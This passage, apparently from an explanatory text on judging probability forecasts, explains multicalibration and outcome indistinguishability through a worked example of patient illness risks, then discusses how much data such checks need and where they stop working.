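Checking calibration within groups also makes it harder to game. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts with a list of groups that can overlap, such as women, smokers and people over 60. Within each group, among the people to whom the model assigns a probability v, about a fraction v should have the outcome. This should hold for every v the model reports.

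Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients, 500 men and 500 women, a risk of 0.3. If 200 of the men and 100 of the women fall ill, the model is calibrated overall, but the rate is 0.4 for men and 0.2 for women. If the list of groups to check includes men and women, the model can't pass by pooling them.

The check needs enough data to distinguish a real error from chance. Suppose the list includes the higher-risk half of the 100 patients with risks from 0.4 to 0.6. Their average risk is 0.55, so a constant report of 0.5 is off by 0.05. But with 50 patients, the observed frequency typically varies by 0.07 through chance alone. The group would need about 400 patients for the gap to be twice the typical variation. Longer lists increase the effect of chance, which also inflated the ProbabilityBench estimates.

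In 2021, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different approach called outcome indistinguishability. For each patient, they simulate an outcome by tossing a coin weighted by the model's predicted probability. A test then receives the patient's record with either the real or the simulated outcome, and accepts or rejects it. The model passes if every test in a chosen collection accepts real and simulated outcomes at nearly the same rate.

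In the example above, one test might accept only men who fall ill. It would accept 20 per cent of real cases but only 15 per cent of simulated ones, so the model would fail.

The demands depend on what the tests can see:

- If they see only the record and the outcome, the model's average report has to be right in every group that the tests can pick out.
- If they also see the model's report for that patient, the requirement is essentially multicalibration.
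- Stronger versions let the tests ask for the model's reports on other patients, or read its code.

None of these versions reveals individual probabilities. In both of the earlier example worlds, 300 of 1,000 patients fall ill. Everyone in world A has a risk of 0.3, while in world B each patient's record determines the outcome. If the rule in world B is too complicated for any test in the collection to detect, a model that reports 0.3 for everyone passes in both worlds, even though it is wrong about every patient in world B.

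Adding more groups, such as the patients on whom two models disagree, can expose some of these errors, as in the method for reconciling forecasts described earlier. But the list of groups can't grow without limit. With one outcome per record, a list of every possible group would include the group of only those patients who happened to fall ill. A report of 0.3 would fail the check on that group even in world A, where it is exactly right, because the group's illness rate is 100%.
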